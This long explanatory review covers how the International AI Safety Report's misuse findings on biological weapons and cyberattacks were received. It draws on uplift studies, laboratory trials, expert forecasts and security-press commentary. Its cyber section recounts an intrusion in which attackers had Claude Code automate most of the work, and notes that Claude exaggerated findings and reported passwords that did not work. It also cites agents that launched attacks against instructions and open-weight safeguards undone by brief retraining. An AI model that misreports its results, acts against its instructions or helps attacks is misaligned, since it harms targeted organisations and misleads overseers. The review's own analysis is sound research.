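# How the International AI Safety Report's Findings on Misuse Were Received and Criticised

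## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what has it said about misuse?

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing text, coding and answering scientific questions. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations back it. The report assesses what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks, but it makes no policy recommendations. It divides the risks into malfunctions, in which a system causes harm that nobody intended; systemic risks, which come from wide deployment across society and the economy; and misuse, which it calls "malicious use", in which a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause harm. People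 disagree about whether the findings on misuse are alarmist, too cautious or about right, especially the findings on biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The summit's statement, the Bletchley Declaration, identified particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, meaning its most capable systems, including misuse and cybersecurity. The British government started the process and provided operational support. Bengio wrote in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) that it mattered to him that the government agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists.

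That document was the interim edition, which came out in May 2024 in time for a second summit, in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris. By the autumn the Chair and the lead writers had decided that "the field is advancing far too fast for a single annual report" (Transformer, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*), and they began to issue Key Updates, short reports between the annual editions. The first, on new capabilities and the risks that follow from them, appeared on 15 October 2025 (PR Newswire, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025), and the second, on safeguards and risk management, on 25 November (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The second full edition (Bengio,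 Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, and narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

An independent team writes the report and has full discretion over its content. For the 2026 edition, the team had over 30 members, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers, and the secretariat was run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Two groups advise the writers. The Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by countries and international organisations, gives only technical feedback. The Senior Advisers include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The United States had a panel member for the first two editions but is not among the countries listed in the 2026 edition. Outside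 specialists comment on early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to both advisory groups, companies, and civil society organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and RAND. The corporate reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose own tests also supply much of the evidence on biological misuse. The writers decide which comments to incorporate, and the Chair has final responsibility.

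### Uplift, marginal risk, open weights and the evidence dilemma

Much of the argument about misuse depends on a few terms, including uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with a baseline such as the internet alone. For example, if three in ten students succeed in growing a harmless bacterium with a search engine, and six in ten succeed in a second group that also has a chatbot, the chatbot's uplift on that task is 30 percentage points.

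The bacterium has to be harmless because a realistic experiment could break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore use what Bengio and colleagues call "benign proxy tasks" in the 2026 edition instead, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. A proxy task can show that a model helps with laboratory work, but specialists have to judge how far that help carries over to a dangerous pathogen, and they disagree.

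Marginal risk is the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible. A chatbot adds almost none by repeating a poison recipe from a library book, but it may add a good deal if it can work out why someone's attempt at the recipe failed. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio noted that biosecurity researchers had few standard tests for measuring marginal risk, which made it hard to compare one tool with another or with what came before.

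Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are public. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. It credited open weights with benefits for research, access and transparency. It also reported that modified open-weight image generators, which their developers no longer control, have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models in ways that make it hard to restore, but in recent experiments researchers undid such protection by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples.

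The evidence dilemma is the report's name for a choice that policymakers face. They can act early on thin evidence and risk adopting measures that prove useless or harmful, or they can wait for better evidence while harm may grow. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced a similar choice in 2025. *International AI Safety Report*, the First Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), recounts that the company could neither establish nor rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stricter protection against help with weapons. It released the model with the stricter protection.

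### The findings on biological weapons and cyberattacks

The report's misuse chapters cover four subjects, and the findings on two of them have stayed comparatively steady. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered AI-assisted fraud and non-consensual intimate imagery well documented, though without good data on how common they are. They also found that the use of AI in influence operations was real but not yet widespread. The wording on the other two subjects has changed a great deal in under two years.

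| | Bengio, May 2024 (interim edition) | Bengio, January 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 (First Key Update) | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | "No strong evidence that current general-purpose AI systems pose this risk". No "clear evidence" of uplift over the internet. Future large-scale threats are "hard to rule out". | "Growing evidence" that AI is "lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons development". Real attempts "still require substantial additional resources and expertise". | AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons". The evidence base "remains limited and contested". | AI systems "match or exceed expert performance on many benchmarks" of relevant knowledge. "Substantial uncertainty remains" about the effect on risk in practice. |
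| **Cyberattacks** | "Not yet any substantial evidence" that AI "can automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks". | AI "can make it easier or faster" for people of varying skill to attack. Systems can do "low- and medium-complexity cybersecurity tasks". | AI "could make it cheaper and faster to execute large-scale cyberattacks". "Significant weaknesses" remain in carrying out a full attack without human guidance. | "Strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI". Fully autonomous attacks "have not been reported". The effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks "remains uncertain". |

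The interim report based its conclusion about biological weapons on a few studies, in which people who planned an attack with a language model did not produce significantly better plans than people who used only the internet. Much of the later change in this assessment came from one model, OpenAI's o1. The January 2025 edition reported OpenAI's tests, in which evaluators rated o1's plans for producing biological weapons above those of experts with a PhD 72% of the time. The success rate at spotting errors in laboratory plans had risen from 57% to 73%. In response, OpenAI raised its own assessment of o1's biological risk from "low" to "medium", and the report included this change in its key findings.

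The same edition acknowledges that the model's instructions omitted safety details, such as a warning that one step would produce an explosive substance. It also notes that OpenAI had not measured how useful the model was to novices, and that no one had published a test of how well novices do laboratory work when following a model's instructions. Without such a test, people could only guess whether a good plan would lead to a working weapon.

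The First Key Update, from October 2025, reported that language models could troubleshoot virology protocols better than 94% of the experts tested, and that three leading developers had released models with extra safeguards as a precaution. Its list of key points makes a stronger claim about biological threats than its section on biological risk supports. The key points use the present tense, describing AI as "uplifting both biological and cyber threats", while the section uses the phrase "could soon assist". The section also notes that many of the studies lack peer review or independent replication, and that there is "significant debate" about whether current systems would substantially help a realistic attacker.

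The 2026 edition makes the report's strongest statement so far about capability, but expresses much the same doubt about consequences. It cites an Anthropic uplift study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with the internet alone. Earlier studies had found small effects or none. The report does not treat those null results as reassuring, because the samples were small, the participants may have been unrepresentative and the models were soon out of date. It also includes the views of experts who think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still hinder novices, and it calls for larger studies. It has less evidence on chemical weapons because evaluators have paid them less attention.

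The biological finding is therefore an inference from tests, with no known attack behind it. The evidence on cyberattacks later included real incidents, but in January 2025 it still came mostly from competitions and benchmarks. In one challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, OpenAI's o1 detected 79% of the vulnerabilities, against 21% for a model from four months earlier. Models were less capable of breaking into live systems. Without guidance, they failed at exercises that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. State-sponsored groups were reportedly already using AI, but for supporting work such as translating technical papers and fixing scripts.

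A year later, criminals could buy ready-made AI attack tools on underground markets, and one developer had reported an intrusion in which the attacker automated 80 to 90% of the work and stepped in only for critical decisions. But Bengio and colleagues did not report a fully autonomous attack in the 2026 edition. In tests, AI systems still issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in an operation and failed to recover from simple errors.

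A rise in recorded attacks may come from AI or from defenders getting better at noticing attacks, so the International AI Safety Report assessed each type of attack separately. It judged it very likely that AI had contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, but rated AI's role in the theft of data and passwords as limited and probably secondary to other causes. According to the report, AI has so far mainly sped up or increased the scale of familiar methods of attack. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI was an open question in January 2025 and remained one in February 2026.

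The 2026 executive summary states one finding more broadly than the evidence supports. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, an AI system found 77% of a set of software flaws that the organisers had planted. The First Key Update called these flaws "synthetic", and the body of the 2026 chapter also explains that they were planted. The executive summary, however, says the system found 77% of "the vulnerabilities present in real software". The software was real, and the system also found some unplanted flaws, but the percentage covers only the planted ones. No one could calculate a share for the unplanted flaws, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a real program contains.

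The findings also cover only the evidence available when each edition was written. Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, and before it came out OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3, that beat earlier models on several of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025. On 23 September 2026 Bengio said, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, that AI agents from leading companies had in recent months "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks". The report's scheme classes these attacks as a malfunction rather than misuse because the agents were acting against instructions, but the 2026 edition's statement about autonomous attacks no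 longer describes what AI systems have done. It would be unfair to fault the writers for missing events after their cut-off.

### Direct responses and indirect criticism

Few published responses address the misuse chapters by name. One is *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia that compares the biological section of the 2026 edition with its predecessor. The post describes "a fundamental shift in AI's relationship with biological research" over the year, a stronger claim than any in the edition's own central verdict. Another is *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary from the think tank BISI. BISI's analysts expect biologists to come under growing pressure to justify keeping tools and data public, and they see "more immediate operational implications" in the cyber findings than in the biological ones. Both pieces are closer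 to interpretation than to criticism, since they accept the findings and discuss their implications.

Indirect criticism disputes one of the report's claims without addressing the report itself. For example, a virologist might argue in a journal that novices would fail in the laboratory however good their chatbot was, without mentioning the report. That argument would still bear on the report's biological finding. Specialists have written far more of this kind of work than they have about the report.

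Such criticism needs careful reading, because it may target a stronger claim than the report makes. A paper that refutes the idea that a chatbot lets anyone build a pandemic virus does not contradict a finding of "substantial uncertainty". The report's writers may also have read the critics already. Bengio and colleagues cited experts who consider the practical barriers for novices high, so an article by one of those experts can count against an alarming reading of the 2026 edition and also be one of the sources for its caution.

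## Do biosecurity specialists find the biological weapons findings alarmist or too mild?

Biosecurity specialists have argued about the biological risks of AI mainly with AI companies, journalists and one another, and seldom with the report's writers. They disagree about how much practical laboratory skill users can gain from an AI model, and about whether novices or people with some scientific training pose the greater risk. Until recently they had little evidence beyond tests of models' knowledge. The first large laboratory trial came out on 18 February 2026, about two weeks after the report's 2026 edition.

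### The sceptical case

A month before the first full edition, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public research on AI and biological attacks in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that the evidence did not support "the popular concerns surrounding AI and biorisk". They considered two ways AI might raise the risk. Language models might give people the information they need to plan an attack, and specialised biological tools, which are AI models that learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences, might help them design something harmful. Their criticism of the Report is indirect, since they were criticising press coverage, company testing and legislation. Peppin and colleagues are mostly AI and policy researchers, some at the AI developer Cohere, and three of them (Stephen Casper, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani) later helped to write the 2026 edition.

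Part of their complaint is about the quality of the evidence. They found four published experiments on planning an attack with a language model. In the earliest, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots, and the researchers warned that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. But the experiment had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not measure uplift. RAND, a research institute, added such a group in a study with 45 participants, and OpenAI did the same with 100. Neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not report how many people took part. The interim edition had reached much the same conclusion in May 2024 from this kind of evidence. The newest models in the four experiments, GPT-4 and Claude 3, are older than o1, the OpenAI model whose results did most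 to change the report's wording in January 2025.

The rest of the complaint concerns the threat model, the account of exactly how AI would lead to harm. An attacker has to form a plan, produce a living agent and then release it. Information helps mostly with the planning. The later stages take equipment, materials and hands-on experience, and Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

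People can accept this argument and still disagree about the risk, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of producing a sound plan and a 1% chance of carrying it out. A chatbot that made every plan sound would raise the overall chance of success from 0.5% to 1%, which doubles the risk but is a tiny increase in absolute terms.

Six months later, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined what eight AI developers had published about biological tests of their models. Ho and Berg wrote it for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and Ho also joined the 2026 edition's writers. Four developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about such tests. The other four relied heavily on question-and-answer benchmarks, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of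 OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already matched or beaten expert scores on most of these benchmarks.

Other tests were too opaque to interpret. In one trial, Anthropic had people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. It set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether a score above 100% was possible, because Anthropic had not published the marking scheme.

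They also noted that benchmarks are more informative when a model fails. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not add much, because the questions leave out most of what makes laboratory work hard. No developer's published tests had properly addressed the two objections sceptics raise most, the need for hands-on skill and the need for access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg quote virologists who say the necessary laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without anyone noticing. However, many people already have access to one.

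Ho and Berg doubted the tests more than the risk. They saw no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop weapons, but they thought this was largely because the tests can reveal so little, and they considered Anthropic "largely justified" in adding protections to Claude Opus 4. Their position is close to the First Key Update's, published four months later.

### Tacit knowledge and the 94% result

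Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words and usually learned by practice. Sceptics treat it as a barrier that no chatbot can remove. A September 2026 research review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, still counted it among the significant barriers for non-experts.

Other specialists think this gives false comfort. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) examined the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical work to build an explosive. They also questioned three models from 2024 about making a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. They argue that the models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon, a much stronger claim than any edition of the report makes. Their evidence does not quite support it. One man's success does not show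 how many others failed, and building an explosive is different from working with living things. The dialogues show what a model can explain, but they do not test what a beginner can do with the explanation.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), researchers at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, make a more careful version of the argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole protocol in the right order, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual covers. They accept that expert judgment is a barrier but think the simplest route to misuse does not require it. As evidence that ordinary skills are common, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that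 American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international genetic engineering competition each year. Most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory, which a lone attacker might not have.

SecureBio also helped to create the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the best-known number in this debate. The test consists of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, often with a photograph, and its designers chose questions that a web search should not answer. To score on a question, a person or model has to pick out every correct statement from a list. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The 2026 edition reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts. That figure is o3's rank among those virologists, and its score could have been well below 94%. Ho and Berg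 considered the test more informative than the other common benchmarks because it targets practical know-how, though they doubted that anyone could infer uplift from multiple-choice questions.

*Biological risk and the AI capability shift*, one of the few direct responses to the report, describes this result as "a qualitative leap" from supplying information to supplying hands-on knowledge that used to take years in a laboratory to acquire. The 2026 edition is more guarded and credits models with "some kinds of 'tacit knowledge'". But the post expresses scepticism about the edition's claim that AI "co-scientists" can now meaningfully support top researchers.

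### From the screen to the laboratory

Two research teams published trials with very different results in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that they solved at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on longer coding and design problems, each either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

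Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so they were roughly 3.4 times as accurate. The team summarises the result as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts. However, the experts had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices did not use them as effectively as they could have.

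AI helped on every set except a long virology design exercise, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that AI would have helped mainly by finding it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others. If they are right about the paper, the marginal risk from AI would be lower where people already have the right document.

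*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt to test in a laboratory whether AI helps novices. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had done bench work before, tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group and three in the internet group had succeeded.

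Staff had also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Some of their observations were still useful. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that researchers should record in detail how people use AI rather than aim for statistical significance, because such studies will rarely be large enough to reach it.

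Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a large trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

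Both groups worked 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI. Three of the five tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed a core sequence that stands in for building a virus from its genetic code.

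Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded and 55.3% of those without it did, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was statistically significant, though it was one of several secondary comparisons. People with AI also got further overall, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

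The results give both sides some support. More than half of the participants without AI taught themselves to grow human cells, a skill that specialists had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. This supports SecureBio's view of basic techniques. But hardly anyone completed all three core tasks, even though the AI group could use o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on the test. That fits the sceptics' view that the work is a long chain of steps.

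### What the trial rules out

Hong and colleagues found that the success rate for the core sequence with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. One more success in the AI group would have moved the ratio to almost exactly 1.

The other interval comes from an analysis the team added after seeing how few people had finished. They fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI makes success on a "typical" task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is sound, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

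| If the true effect of AI were to ... | Core sequence (0.24 to 2.62) | "Typical" task (0.74 to 2.62) |
|---|---|---|
| halve the success rate | not ruled out | unlikely |
| make no difference | not ruled out | not ruled out |
| double the success rate | not ruled out | not ruled out |
| triple the success rate | unlikely | unlikely |
| multiply it by five | unlikely | unlikely |

The trial is thus good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. Its planners had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of about 2.15, which lies inside both intervals. Given how rare success actually was, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result therefore neither proves that AI gives novices no help nor establishes 1.42 as a real gain.

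The estimate of 1.42 also applies to only one task, and a weapon would require many. The same advantage at each of three independent steps would give a combined advantage of almost 2.9. But the team's model estimated 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Other features of the trial limit what it can show about a real attacker. A real attack would be harder in some ways, because the attacker would also have to find materials, set up a laboratory and join the tasks into a single project. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, stronger motivation and more practice with AI than a four-hour training course provides. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, presents the result as a snapshot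 of AI in mid-2025.

The result surprised the specialists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts that Parry, Williams and colleagues collected while the trial was under way from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% would with it. The AI group would then have had about 21 successes, but it had four.

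The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. These forecasts imply only a modest benefit from AI, so the virologists' main mistake was to overestimate what beginners could do, with or without AI. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%.

These forecasts also come closest to a poll of how specialists rate the danger. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the results came out, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Respondents would put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that AI multiplied novices' success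 by five.

A Federation of American Scientists report (2026) on a workshop held that January describes broad agreement among specialists that advances in AI and biology are changing biological risk. Specialists can evidently agree on this general point and still give very different numerical estimates.

Writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, says he thinks it suggests that the risk is lower than most experts had believed from the benchmarks alone. He warns against treating the trial as conclusive, partly because participants may not have known how to get the most out of the models. Timing is also a problem, because developers launched four new frontier models during the trial, which cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. Righetti proposes a new trial about every six months.

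A later reanalysis for SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), complicates the sceptics' reading of the trial. To assemble DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces and method, which they could do at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right pieces, but only 12 finished the task, so the bench work looked like the obstacle. The reanalysis checked the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that many people had ordered the right pieces along with wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started their last attempt with a combination that could have worked, which puts the success rate at the bench as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

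The models caused much of the trouble by often giving wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They describe 41% as an upper figure, and the 29 may have been the more able participants. Still, if bad advice partly held novices back in 2025, that obstacle will shrink as models improve. The forecasters expected only slow change, predicting that 7% of novices would complete the core sequence with AI in a repeat trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

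### Novices or trained people

Some specialists think the argument about novices misses the greater danger, which comes from users with biological training. These users can ask better questions and are more likely to notice when a model is wrong, which is where the novices in Boston struggled. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may depend on what the user already knows, and that experts may use AI to move into neighbouring fields. METR published Righetti's call for trials with experts, which he expects to be much harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the work is new.

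The available evidence comes from planning exercises. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists with doctorates scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale when they used AI, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial with 33 participants in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes tests of that model. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference, but evaluators considered none of the plans fully workable.

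Whether trained people "gain more" depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or relative to the starting score. The biologists' average score rose by 27 percentage points, to 1.7 times its former level. Zhang's novices improved by only about 12 points, but to 3.4 times their former level. The tasks were different, so the two results cannot show which group gains more. They suggest that novices can gain proportionally more and still end up far less capable. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of AI with trained people.

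In September 2026, *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) described five cases disclosed by Anthropic in which scientists used Claude for biological research that the company found concerning. The cases show that trained people do make worrying requests. They don't measure uplift, because they include no comparison with what those scientists could have done without Claude.

Newer systems may help trained people differently, by doing more of the work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, can "raise the ceiling" for experts by letting them test many more designs. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND assessment, found that agents could manage a first interaction with specialised biological tools, which might also let less expert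 people use those tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that testing agents and tools separately may miss what they can do together.

Automation could also eventually weaken the argument from hands-on skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed faults, and Turner notes that the work does not show that a novice could do anything dangerous there.

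The case for focusing on trained people also has a weakness. There are far fewer of them than novices, and some could do harm without AI, so AI would add little to the risk they pose. The worry is greatest for people in between, such as a biologist from another field who has laboratory skills but lacks one kind of expertise, and researchers have tested this group least.

### How the 2026 edition handled the dispute

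The 2026 edition went to press before Hong and colleagues published, though it mentions that results from an industry-funded study of novices were still pending. Its main evidence of uplift is the Anthropic trial whose threshold had puzzled Ho and Berg. It calls this trial a "real-world uplift study", which many readers will take to mean laboratory work. Ho and Berg had listed the same trial among studies that are often text-based and do not capture hands-on skill.

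The edition concludes from such studies and from the new benchmarks that AI may provide "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone", and adds that larger studies should confirm this. The 2026 trials support this conclusion for planning and problem-solving on a screen, but not for laboratory work, where the one large study found a modest benefit at most. The edition's main verdict, that "substantial uncertainty remains" about the effect on actual risk, still holds. The edition states this in the same paragraph as the 94% result and gives material barriers as one reason for the uncertainty, so sceptics who accuse it of ignoring those barriers are mistaken.

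Neither of the direct responses from early 2026 accuses the edition of alarmism. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* concludes from it that AI's abilities in biology are advancing "faster than our ability to govern them", and calls for laboratory studies of uplift. The think tank BISI is more concerned about specialised biological tools. Developers have already released many of these for anyone to download, and BISI's analysts doubt that safeguards on the leading chatbots will do much about them. The edition itself cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards.

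Specialists who worry about AI helping trained people have more reason to find the edition too mild. It acknowledges the dispute when discussing chat interfaces for biological tools, and its list of evidence gaps includes the debate over whether AI mainly makes experienced attackers more efficient or enables beginners. But the chapter's opening key points, which are all that many policymakers will read, name only novices as people a model might help to create a weapon.

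## Do cybersecurity specialists find the cyberattack findings alarmist or too mild?

The report's findings on cyberattacks drew more direct responses than those on biological weapons, mostly from the security trade press. Commentators there largely accepted the findings. Those who complained said readers might find one of the findings too reassuring.

The 2026 edition claims that attackers use AI in real operations, that AI systems cannot reliably carry out a long, multi-stage attack on their own, and that nobody knows whether AI has made attacks more numerous or more severe overall. Specialists readily agreed with the first claim. The second was out of date within months. The third still stands, although British officials reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks were rising.

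### Attackers already use AI

Nobody in the security press seems to have disputed that attackers use AI. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* reported the finding without criticism to its readers in corporate and physical security. Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk review*, published by the organisers of a security conference, highlighted the ready-made attack tools on underground markets and argued that less skilled criminals can do real damage once they can try things faster and more cheaply.

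Responding to the 2026 edition, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the British security firm NCC Group, told the technology news site TechInformed that the absence of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk". He said attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities and to develop exploits, the code that takes advantage of them, and called AI-enabled attacks "the new normal". Black Hat MEA's *Attackers don't need AGI* makes the same case, arguing that criminals can manage without artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks, as long as their tools get cheaper and quicker.

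Anley and Black Hat MEA are criticising the emphasis. They worry that people will take comfort from the lack of autonomous attacks, when they think autonomy was never what mattered most. Bengio and colleagues did not present that lack as reassuring, and their chapter's key points begin with the evidence that attackers use AI. Some headlines still led with the missing autonomy. The Register's was *AI agents can't yet pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks*, but The Register also told readers not to relax, because this was a "'when, not if' scenario".

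The weak point is the reliance on AI companies' own reports. TechInformed cites a 2025 report by the telecoms company Verizon, which found evidence of attackers using generative AI "as reported by the AI platforms themselves". AI companies cannot see attackers who run open-weight models on private machines, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so company disclosures probably miss a good deal of misuse. The companies also have a commercial interest in showing that their models are powerful and their monitoring is good. The 2026 edition concedes that incident reports and companies' research on attackers are rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence, but it says little about the companies' motives.

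### Doubts about the November 2025 intrusion

The best-known case is an intrusion campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company said Chinese state-backed spies had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to automate 80 to 90% of the work. The Register described Anthropic's account as "perhaps the best, and scariest, evidence" of how much AI now helps attackers.

But Ars Technica reported that month that outside researchers doubted the percentage. One of them, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, could not see why the model would obey attackers so readily while giving everyone else refusals and nonsense. Researchers also complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that defenders normally use to check such an account. Anthropic itself reported that the attackers had targeted about 30 organisations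 and got into only a few, and that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that did not work.

It is also unclear whether the 80 to 90% refers to hours, commands or stages of the operation. Suppose it refers to hours, and a spy used to need ten hours for each target. If AI does 80% of the work, the spy needs two hours and can attack five times as many targets. At 90%, the spy needs one hour and can attack ten times as many, double the number at 80%. But if the figure counts commands, the time saved could be much smaller, because AI may issue thousands of trivial commands while a person spends hours on one hard decision.

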